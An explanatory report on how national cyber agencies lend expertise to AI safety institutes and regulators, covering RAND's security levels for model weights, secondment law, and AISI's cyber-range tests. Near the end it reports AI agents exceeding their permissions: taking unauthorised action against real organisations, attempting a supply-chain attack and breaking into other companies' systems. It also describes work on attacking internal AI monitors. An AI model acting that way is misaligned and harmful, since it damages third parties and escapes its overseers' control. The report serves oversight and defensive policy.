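# Lending expertise from national cyber agencies to AI regulators and AI safety institutes

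## What does judging an AI developer's security require?

National cyber agencies defend computer networks and advise others on how to secure them. Governments have more recently set up bodies to test or supervise the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, and these often lack people who know how a foreign intelligence service breaks into a company. A cyber agency can lend this expertise by posting staff to the AI body temporarily while still employing them (a secondment, or "detail" in American usage), giving advice, testing models jointly, or joining a shared taskforce.

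The value of lending cyber agency experts depends on the task. Most public cooperation of this kind goes into measuring what AI models can do. Checking whether a developer could stop a foreign state from stealing a model requires deeper access to the company and, for the strongest attackers, knowledge that few people outside government have.

### Who lends and who borrows

In Britain, the agency with expertise to lend is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The United States has both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also runs a cybersecurity arm, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. France has ANSSI, the national agency for the security of information systems, and Germany has the BSI,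 the Federal Office for Information Security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the member states' own agencies. The NCSC and the NSA's cybersecurity arm are part of organisations that also break into foreign networks. The other four agencies are not, and they know state intruders mainly from defending against them.

The NSA's director announced the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023 and placed it within the unit through which the NSA works with private industry, according to the Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The centre, referred to here as "the NSA security centre", is now called the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The new name refers to the same technology and fits a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence"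 instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

The US borrower began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In June 2025, NIST announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI already has a link to the intelligence world through its interim director, *Adam Beaumont*, whose page on the government's website lists an earlier post as GCHQ's Chief AI Officer.

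CAISSI and AISI are AI institutes, meaning government bodies that test models and give advice but cannot compel developers to do anything. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with companies. An AI regulator can demand information or impose penalties. The main example here is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

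An institute therefore sees only as much of a company's security as the company chooses to show. A regulator can see more, but the powers on the Commission's list cover models and information and do not include a trial attack on a company's network.

### Why a state would steal a model

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains that this makes weights an attractive target because a thief gets the model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, while running a stolen copy would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The thief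 also avoids the work of gathering data and improving the training method.

A state that steals a rival's model doesn't have to develop one itself, and can use the stolen model for cyber operations or weapons research, free of the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

The size of a model's weights helps the defender. A frontier model in 2024 already took up terabytes, so nobody can memorize the weights and leave with them, as an engineer can with the model's design.

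The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. However, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The absence of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

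### Testing the model and testing the company

Capability testing measures what a model can do, such as break into a network or help someone make a chemical weapon. CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was a test of this kind. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the model with open weights on 16 June 2026, so anyone could download it. A tester could run it in their own laboratory without visiting Z.ai, reading its access rules or speaking to its staff. There was also no reason to assess how well Z.ai guarded the weights, because it had already published them.

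A developer security assessment examines whether the company's people, buildings and systems could keep an attacker from the model weights. In one test that RAND describes, a team of hired attackers (a "red team") tries to steal the weights from the developer's systems. The team knows the design and the code, and some members start with the access of a disloyal employee. The test produces a list of routes by which the weights could be stolen. There seems to be no published account of a government body running this test on a frontier developer.

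The imbalance extends beyond governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of frontier AI as they stood in December 2025. Assessors concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, and most had only the access of an ordinary customer. Outsiders seldom have enough access to check a developer's security, even though information security was the only one of four risk categories that the paper found fully covered in company policies, in the Californian and New York frontier AI laws and in the EU's code of practice.

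Cyber agencies' work can also concern AI models' capabilities rather than developers' security. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US executive order directs the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA on a classified benchmark for AI models.

### RAND's five security levels

Judging a developer's security requires specifying which attackers it should be able to resist. Assessors usually use the scale that RAND published in 2024, which sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It defines each security level (SL) by the class of attacker that a system could probably hold off. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

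| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but resists copying; an elite outside red team; two independent layers of defence |
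| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; testers with experience of intelligence agencies; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in all | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight layers |

SL4 is the first level meant to defend against state-level attackers, who have the money, staff, time and intelligence support of a leading government. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

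The scale is also least settled at its upper levels. The 32 experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same data centre meets SL4.

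RAND offered the levels as guidance and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Developers have still drawn on them. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company bases its measures on RAND's report and promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) keeps the 2024 scheme's levels for weights and adds five parallel levels for research know-how. A task force of more than 50 participants is developing a technical standard for SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

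There is no clear sign that any government has made the levels binding. Official interest is growing, at least in Washington. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. But IAPS's *After Mythos* still argues that the White House needs to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

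### What the assessor has to do

An assessor has to start with the design and find every copy of the weights and every program that can read them. This search covers five settings that RAND distinguishes: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations run by customers. An AI specialist can do much of this, but a cyber specialist would struggle to do it alone.

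One security measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model's weights. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives defenders time to notice. Whether the company can work under such a limit depends on what its legitimate users need to send, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about this. AI specialists also know the attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers to a great many queries.

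Documents describe how a company means to work, so the assessor also has to interview staff about what happens in practice, including who can access the weights and whether the security team can stop a product launch. In the talk *Security*, a specialist in data-centre protection said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. An AI specialist can ask most of these questions, preferably alongside someone who has investigated real breaches and can tell when an answer leaves something out. Companies will worry about what information the interviewers take away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the assessment team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

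Someone then has to test the developer's defences by attacking them. Good testers check documented requirements, but they also look for failures nobody expected and chain small weaknesses together. Commercial security firms do this routinely, and their tests may well be enough for judging defences against criminals and many insiders. They are less informative about defences against states, because one team's failure to get in is weak evidence that a stronger team would also fail. That is presumably why RAND's SL4 calls for testers with experience of intelligence agencies, as well as a company security team that can discover unknown software flaws.

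Judging the risks from insiders and suppliers also requires counter-intelligence experience. RAND's list of ways to gain access to model weights includes bribing or blackmailing an employee, planting a job candidate and putting pressure on the organisation. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors. An AI specialist can trace which outside code a training system depends on, but is unlikely to know how a foreign service recruits an engineer or whether it has leverage over a chip supplier. Counter-intelligence staff learn about these things through their work, and some of what they know is secret.

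All of this requires knowing how state intruders work now. RAND identified 38 ways to attack, and its experts rated eight of them as probably out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. The experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, as one would expect when most of the evidence is secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. An outside assessor who also lacks it will test the company against publicly known attacks, but RAND gives examples of states using new methods years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

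Some of this experience exists outside government because agency staff move to private firms. They normally lose access to new intelligence when they leave. To see it, an assessor needs both a security clearance (official permission granted after vetting) and an agency willing to share.

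## How can a cyber agency lend its expertise?

A cyber agency can send one of its experts to work at an AI regulator or AI safety institute, or it can send only its experts' conclusions. An expert who works there for a year can teach colleagues to examine companies' defences themselves after the expert leaves, while a letter stating that one defence is inadequate settles only that case.

### Six forms of help

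A secondment gives the borrowing body an expert's full working time and lets its staff watch how the expert works. The lending agency loses a scarce specialist during the posting.

A standing taskforce regularly brings together officials from several agencies, who usually keep their existing jobs. It can put a question to all of them at once, and its members learn whom to call. But they still answer to their own managers, who may have other priorities.

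A cyber agency can give formal advice on a specific question. For example, the borrowing body might describe a developer's data centre, and the agency would reply with its view. A law can require a regulator to consult the agency before making a decision, but the advice may be superficial if the agency has nobody free to work on it.

A cyber agency and an AI institute can also design a test together. The agency knows which steps of a real break-in are hard, and the institute knows how to run a model through many attempts and score them. The classified benchmark that the US Treasury is to work on with the NSA and CISA appears to be such a project. Joint design suits capability testing better than assessments of a developer's security, which need the company's cooperation each time.

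Jointly signed guidance is a set of recommendations that several agencies publish under their names. Developers can use it without asking anyone, and it remains available after the people who drafted it leave. However, a public document can't contain secrets, and it can't show whether a company has followed it.

Finally, a borrowing body can hire former agency staff permanently. This is a transfer rather than a loan, because the expert has no job to return to at the agency.

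Official rules set many of the terms of a secondment. For the other forms, the table shows the usual arrangement, but individual agreements can differ.

| Form | Who pays | Who gives the person instructions | Who owns the findings | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Lender or borrowing body, depending on the country and the length | Mainly the borrowing body | The borrowing body, if the rules or the agreement provide for it | Methods that colleagues learned, and contacts |
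| Standing taskforce | Each member's own agency | Each member's own agency | The agency that did the work, or all of them | Contacts and shared papers |
| Formal advice or duty to consult | The cyber agency, unless the borrowing body buys the work | The cyber agency | The cyber agency owns the advice; the borrowing body owns its decision | An answer to one question |
| Joint test design | Each side pays its own staff | Each side's managers, under a common plan | Whoever the agreement names | A test that the borrowing body can repeat, if it holds all the parts |
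| Jointly signed guidance | Each signatory | Each signatory | All signatories | A public text that slowly goes out of date |
| Permanent recruitment | The borrowing body | The borrowing body | The borrowing body | The expert, without access to new intelligence |

### Loans between British departments

The British government's guide *Civil Service secondments and loans* distinguishes between two kinds of posting. On a "secondment", a civil servant works for an outside organisation while the Civil Service keeps paying them, and on a "loan", they work for another department, which usually pays them. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so an NCSC expert who went there would be on loan.

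Under the November 2025 version of the government's *Loans policy*, an expert lent for less than six months stays on the home department's payroll, counts towards its headcount and remains under its performance management system. On a longer loan, all of this moves to the host from the first day. Departments should normally avoid billing each other for salaries, partly because such bills attract 20 per cent VAT. If the NCSC lent AISI a specialist for five months, it would therefore lose that person's work and still pay their salary, whereas AISI would pay the salary on a year-long loan.

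A loan normally lasts no more than two years, and all parties have to agree the terms in writing before it starts. In an emergency, they can do the paperwork up to two weeks after the person has started. Either department can end the loan early by giving notice, for example because of an urgent business need. The written agreement has to cover who owns the findings, because the policy doesn't. The policy also doesn't mention the intelligence agencies, and the NCSC, as part of GCHQ, may have its own terms for lending people.

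AISI could also borrow staff from a commercial security firm. According to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026), people seconded into the Civil Service must meet their own employer's standards and follow civil service rules on ethics and confidentiality, including the Official Secrets Act.

### Details and purchased services in the United States

American law makes lending between departments harder. Section 3341 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets the head of a department move employees among that department's own bureaus by written order, for renewable periods of up to 120 days. The Commerce Secretary could use this power to send staff from elsewhere in the department to CAISSI. It doesn't allow the NSA, which is part of the defence department, or CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, to send anyone to Commerce.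 The Department of Commerce's *Details* (1971), an internal order, states that a department head has no authority to lend staff to another department unless a law permits it.

The general law that permits it is the Economy Act of 1932, now section 1535 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. It applies where no more specific statute does, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.502-2 The Economy Act*. One agency may order goods or services from another on four conditions:

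- The ordering agency has the money.
- Its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest.
- The other agency can provide what it wants, or get it by contract.
- A commercial business could not provide it as conveniently or cheaply.

The ordering agency pays the actual cost. CAISSI might struggle to justify paying a government agency to assess developers' security, because commercial firms already sell such tests. It would have a better case for buying knowledge of how state hackers operate, which few firms can offer.

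The Act covers services as well as people. CAISSI could pay for an NSA expert to join it for six months, or pay the NSA to examine equipment and send a report. If it buys only the report, its staff may learn that the equipment is unsafe without learning how the NSA found out.

Agencies have less freedom to lend people for free. In *Questions Concerning the Detailing of HHS Employees* (1985), GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, ruled that lending staff without reimbursement is generally improper. The health department had lent out 78 employees at a cost of $1.776 million, many of them for work unrelated to their usual jobs. Congress gives each agency money for particular purposes, so an agency that pays a person to do another agency's work spends that money on the wrong purpose, and the borrower receives more than Congress gave it. GAO allowed two exceptions. An agency may lend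 someone for free if the work relates to what it ordinarily does and helps it achieve its own purposes. It may also do so briefly when the borrower has no other practical way to get the help and the cost is negligible.

The allowance for small costs is narrow. GAO's *B-211373.2* (1988) describes a case in which the National Labor Relations Board wanted to lend 15 to 20 judges at a cost of almost $700,000, which was far too much to qualify. A cyber agency would probably do better to rely on its own mission. The NSA could argue that keeping foreign spies away from American models is already part of its cybersecurity work, but it would have to show that the loan helps it do that work. GAO drew on 1942 rulings that it isn't enough for the lender to find the results interesting or even useful.

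In 2022, Congress created another route, a rotation programme for cyber staff. A detail lasts between 180 days and a year and can be extended by 60 days. Employees must agree to work for their home agency afterwards for as long as the detail lasted, which reduces the agency's risk of losing a specialist to the borrower. The programme expires in June 2027.

Arranging a detail takes two and a half to three months on average, according to *External details*, a handbook page from TTS, a technology unit of the General Services Administration. An institute that learns of a new model a few weeks before its release would have to use someone it had already borrowed.

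It is also hard to find out how often agencies lend people. Congress used to require annual reports on details, but this requirement ended in 2000. It had exempted certain intelligence agencies, so the reports probably showed little about NSA staff.

### Seconded national experts in the EU

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it can borrow officials from member states as "seconded national experts". The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) sets the terms, and it still governs new postings, according to the European Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026). The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary and remains responsible for social security. The Commission normally adds allowances, but it can also take "cost-free" experts and pay only the expenses of their work. A first posting lasts six months to two years,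 and the Commission can extend it to four years, or exceptionally to six.

These rules are much clearer than the British and American ones about who may instruct the expert and who owns the work. The expert must work solely in the EU's interest and may not take instructions from any government, including the one that pays their salary. The Commission owns all rights in the work, and only it can approve the results and sign official documents based on them.

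National experts have limited authority. They assist Commission staff and cannot hold middle or senior management duties. They normally attend outside meetings as observers or in a delegation led by a Commission official. A specialist from Germany's BSI could help the AI Office study a developer's answers about its security, but would need special written permission to represent the Office alone at a meeting with that developer. Both the specialist and the BSI would also have to confirm in writing that they knew of no conflict of interest.

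The expert must have worked for at least a year for the home employer, which must normally be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. Other public bodies, such as agencies and regulatory institutes, need an exemption. France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI probably count as state administrations despite their names. ENISA is an EU body, so its staff would presumably need a different arrangement.

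The lender can recall its expert with three months' notice, or immediately if its "essential interests" require it. The BSI might recall an expert immediately during a major attack on German networks, which could also be when the AI Office most wants the expert.

### One loan from request to return

Suppose AISI wants to judge whether a developer could protect its model weights from a foreign state. It asks the NCSC for someone who has investigated hacking by states, and an NCSC analyst is interested. This example assumes that the NCSC follows the general civil service rules.

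AISI describes the job, which requires it to work out what skill it lacks. The analyst writes a business case explaining what she could offer AISI and how the NCSC would benefit. Her manager then has to agree to release her. The request could easily fail at this stage, because in a crisis the NCSC needs people who understand state attacks. A comparable Welsh Government policy (2026) lets managers keep someone whose post is critical to the business, provided they explain the specific reasons to the employee.

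The manager agrees to twelve months, so AISI pays the analyst from the first day. The two bodies also need to settle who owns her reports, whether she may ask her old colleagues for help, and what she may tell them about the developer.

An expert on loan from a cyber agency already has a security clearance, but she can discuss secret material only with colleagues who have one too, and only in a suitable room. Unless the borrowing body arranges for both, she may be unable to tell anyone there the most useful things she knows. Borrowers also differ in whether an expert without clearance can start work. The Commission requires any necessary clearance before a national expert begins, while the Commerce Department's 1971 order allows some employees to do non-sensitive work while they wait for clearance.

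For her first assignment, the analyst studies the developer's description of its defences, which the company gave AISI voluntarily. She goes through it with two AISI engineers, marking where she would expect an intruder to start, such as server administrators' accounts. She shows the engineers which records would reveal an earlier attempt, and together they draft questions for the company's security team. The engineers learn an approach they can use with the next developer.

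The company also relies on a particular network device to protect the weights. The analyst asks the NCSC whether a state could get past it, and the NCSC says AISI should assume so but gives no reasons. With only that answer, AISI can urge the company to add another layer of defence, but it can't explain why, check whether the warning still holds a year later, or apply the same reasoning to another device.

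The balance would be different if AISI had asked her to help design a test of whether models can break into a network. AISI could then keep using her knowledge after she left by running the test on new models, at least until attackers changed their methods.

Under the civil service guide, when she returns she should brief her NCSC colleagues, evaluate the loan with senior staff and plan how to use what she has learned. These steps help the NCSC benefit from her experience of how an AI company protects its models. The guide has no similar steps for passing knowledge to the host, so AISI has to organise its own handover, preferably by having one of its engineers lead an assessment while she is still there to correct mistakes. If she accepts a permanent job at AISI, the loan becomes a transfer and the NCSC has to train or find another analyst.

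## What does the NCSC do for the UK AI Security Institute?

The NCSC analyst's year at AISI is an invented example, and neither body seems to have published details of a real loan. Their publicly known relationship is looser than that. The NCSC advises AISI on the simulated networks it uses for hacking tests, does some research with it, and turns AISI's results into advice for British organisations. Most of this work concerns what AI models can do to other people's networks, rather than how well developers protect their own.

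### The link from 2023 to 2025

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher. By September, the taskforce's advisory board included two senior national security advisers and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Someone of her rank can recommend people and make introductions, but won't do hands-on technical work such as examining a company's servers.

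The Taskforce got its hands-on help with cybersecurity through a partnership with Trail of Bits, a private security firm. That September it also announced the secondments of Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who came from a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, rather than a cyber agency. They were to help develop tests of AI's effects on society.

The next three progress reports don't mention anyone on secondment from the NCSC or GCHQ either. In October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 partner organisations, all outside government. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, put the number of partners at over 20 and advertised for someone to lead the institute's cyber work. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentions secondments, but only between AISI and its Canadian counterpart.

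This is weak evidence that the NCSC lent nobody. Hogarth used the reports to recruit AI researchers, so he had much more reason to name people who had left DeepMind or OpenAI than to name an intelligence officer, even if GCHQ had allowed it. The intelligence agencies also shared some of what they knew. Before the AI safety summit of November 2023, the government published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information.

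In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and told Parliament that AISI would work with the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise (Kyle, 2025). He announced a new AISI team that would research criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, but no team, staff or money for the NCSC. His examples of the risks AISI would study were all harmful uses of a model, such as developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or committing fraud, and did not include theft of the model.

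AISI has announced agreements with the American, Canadian and Australian institutes, and with companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but there seems to be no published memorandum between AISI and the NCSC, and no count of staff who have moved between them. Two parts of the same government can cooperate without a public agreement, but outsiders then can't tell who pays for the work, who directs it or who owns the findings.

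### Adam Beaumont's move from GCHQ

AISI's clearest personal link to the intelligence agencies came in autumn 2025, when Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became its interim director. He replaced Oliver Ilott, whom the department had promoted, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Beaumont's move was probably permanent rather than a loan. Neither Transformer nor his official profile, *Adam Beaumont*, mentions a loan, a secondment or a right to return. But a long loan between departments, with the host paying the salary, can look the same from outside. The word "interim" doesn't settle the question, because it describes the post rather than his contract.

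Beaumont had led an AI research laboratory, built partnerships with private companies on security, and advised on security policy in London and Washington. Transformer expected his appointment to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. This seems plausible, because a director who knows GCHQ knows whom to call there and can explain why AISI needs help. But his public biography describes leadership and AI work and doesn't mention investigating break-ins, and a director has little time to teach engineers that skill.

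A link that depends on one person can also end when that person's job changes. Henry de Zoete was AISI's chief executive by December 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It isn't clear what role Beaumont had by then.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Kyle also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) as a partner for AISI. The government announced LASR in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to add to it. LASR studies how AI affects national security, including how attackers might use AI and how to protect AI systems from attack.

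AISI is one of several partners in LASR. GCHQ, the NCSC and Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, bring knowledge of threats and of the problems that government needs to solve. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast contribute academic research, and Plexal, an innovation company, helps connect LASR with industry. AISI is well placed to contribute its experience of testing frontier models.

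This arrangement lets NCSC specialists and AISI researchers work on the same problem without either body giving up staff. It could also help with developer security assessments. If LASR researchers found a new way to tamper with a model during training, for example, an assessor would know to check for it. But someone would still have to inspect the developer, and neither the laboratory's purpose nor Kyle's statement includes that.

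### Who measures and who advises

AISI's blog also lists a September 2025 collaboration with the NCSC on how to report weaknesses in AI safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model. In cybersecurity, a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the flaw. The two bodies explored how far this practice could work for AI. In spring 2026, AISI shared further work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI.

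More often, AISI measures what models can do and the NCSC tells organisations how to respond. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this division of work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. A hospital or manufacturer can't do much with a doubling time alone, so the NCSC's job is to explain which systems to disconnect and how quickly to repair the rest.

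The NCSC also draws on AISI's expertise. The NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of how quickly models are improving, but warns that tests in artificial environments are a limited guide to real use. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which AISI's parent department and the NCSC run jointly, has tried out frontier models on the government's own systems. These trials found more than 400 real flaws in public sector software, which the government then had to fix.

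### Test networks built with NCSC advice

The best-documented result of the NCSC's work with AISI is a series of simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI places a model in a range and measures how far its attack gets. In April 2026, it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI then built harder ranges "in consultation with the NCSC".

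The hardest of these is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's network, which has three separate groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate work, management, and research and development. Each group has its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over one shouldn't automatically control the others. Staff who manage the network must use a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors individual machines.

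Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and access to the network, but no username or password. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research group's main administrator password, which would give it control of the group's Windows systems. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in The Last Ones, but it planted none in Zero Energy and told the models only what to achieve.

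| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models tested their own ideas about how the defences worked, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired tools when they needed them. AISI hadn't seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

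#### What the NCSC contributed

The NCSC helped review Zero Energy's security architecture (how the network's parts are separated and protected). SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build it. The public accounts leave out how many NCSC staff took part, how long they spent, what they changed, and whether they drew on secret knowledge of real attacks.

Even a short review could have been valuable. If a simulated network has unrealistic gaps in its defences, a model's success against it is weak evidence of danger to a real one. AI researchers may not notice such gaps, but people who advise British organisations on their networks probably would.

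Despite the review, the finished range contained an important mistake. A router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. It isn't known whether the NCSC examined the router settings or only the design. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to isolate the next version of the range better and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

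#### How much the result proves

The router error means the result mainly concerns what a model can do once it has a foothold. Other features made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. The network also lacked the latest security updates, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions.

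It is harder to say how the range compares with real networks overall. Zero Energy lacks the cloud services that most organisations use, but it also lacks their careless users and old equipment. AISI pointed out that the models might have done even better with more computing time, better supporting software or human guidance.

In a separate post about the result, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. But he cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

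That last judgement depends on how well British companies protect themselves, which AISI's test could not measure. Haigh based the judgement on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. This may be the clearest public example of what the NCSC adds to AISI's work, and it required no secondment.

Haigh also used AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and inferred from it that models as good at hacking as Astra would probably be available for anyone to download during 2027. He told organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, fix flaws within hours rather than days, and take systems offline if they couldn't monitor or update them. He acknowledged that this advice wasn't new but said it had become more urgent.

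Zero Energy matters to AI developers because a thief who wants model weights also needs to get into a company's research systems. The test suggests that some of the skilled work involved may become cheap, which could eventually allow criminals to attempt attacks that once required a much larger team. But AISI built both the network and its defences, so the test can't show whether any particular developer would withstand such an attack.

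### The missing assessments of developers

None of the blog posts AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 is presented as an assessment of a developer's own security. The nearest examples cover other kinds of protection. For instance, in September 2025 AISI described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on "model security", but this work was on safeguards against misuse, which don't stop a spy from copying the weights.

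In July 2026, AISI described how it attacks the monitors that frontier companies use internally to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). This work comes closer to a security assessment because it examines a system inside the company. Some of the skills would carry over, such as looking for actions that a monitor fails to detect. But an assessor would also have to examine the company's other defences.

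In October 2026, AISI also set out the technical practices it believes frontier developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry to develop them. A future assessor could check companies against these practices, but publishing them doesn't show which companies follow them.

AISI or the NCSC may have privately assessed a developer's security. The company would have good reason to keep the results confidential, since a list of its weaknesses would help an attacker, and secrecy rules could prevent the NCSC from confirming that the work took place. But outsiders have no basis for assuming that such assessments happen, or for judging how thorough they are and whether companies fix the weaknesses found.

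### A plan for incidents involving AI agents

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given the agents it was testing access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Some agents then took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. One of the models involved, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that its targets rely on.

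AI companies had similar incidents that summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. In August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded that developers and users of such systems need strong safeguards, real-time supervision and plans for when something goes wrong. He warned against relying on detecting incidents after they happen. This advice also applied to AISI, which had detected its own incident only once data was leaving. AISI later ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

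On 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work together on how to respond to and contain such incidents. The combination makes sense because AISI can study why an agent behaved as it did, and the NCSC knows how to trace an intrusion and help the victim recover. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many details were still undecided, and the coverage of the speech mentions no secondments or shared budget.

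Narayan also said the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to help deal with AI threats. The changes would cover how organisations identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, objected that the announcement contained few firm commitments. Its public policy lead, Nuala Polo, said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said the duty to report incidents was still under consideration and might apply only to the essential services that suffer an attack, not to the AI company whose model caused it.

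Polo was criticising the whole package, and the three bodies can start planning together without a new law, but her objection matters for their work too. In July, AISI could investigate quickly because the agents were running on its own systems. When an agent belongs to a company, the company has the records of what it did. If only the victim has to report, investigators may know that someone broke in without knowing that an AI agent did it or which instructions it was following.

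Delay is another problem, because a joint team that hears about an incident months later can still study it but can no longer contain it. Neal Swaelens of the security company Manifold Security pointed out that OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal took months to be found and disclosed. He argued that a reporting duty would achieve little unless companies also monitored what their agents were doing.

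### How AISI lost and regained access to American models

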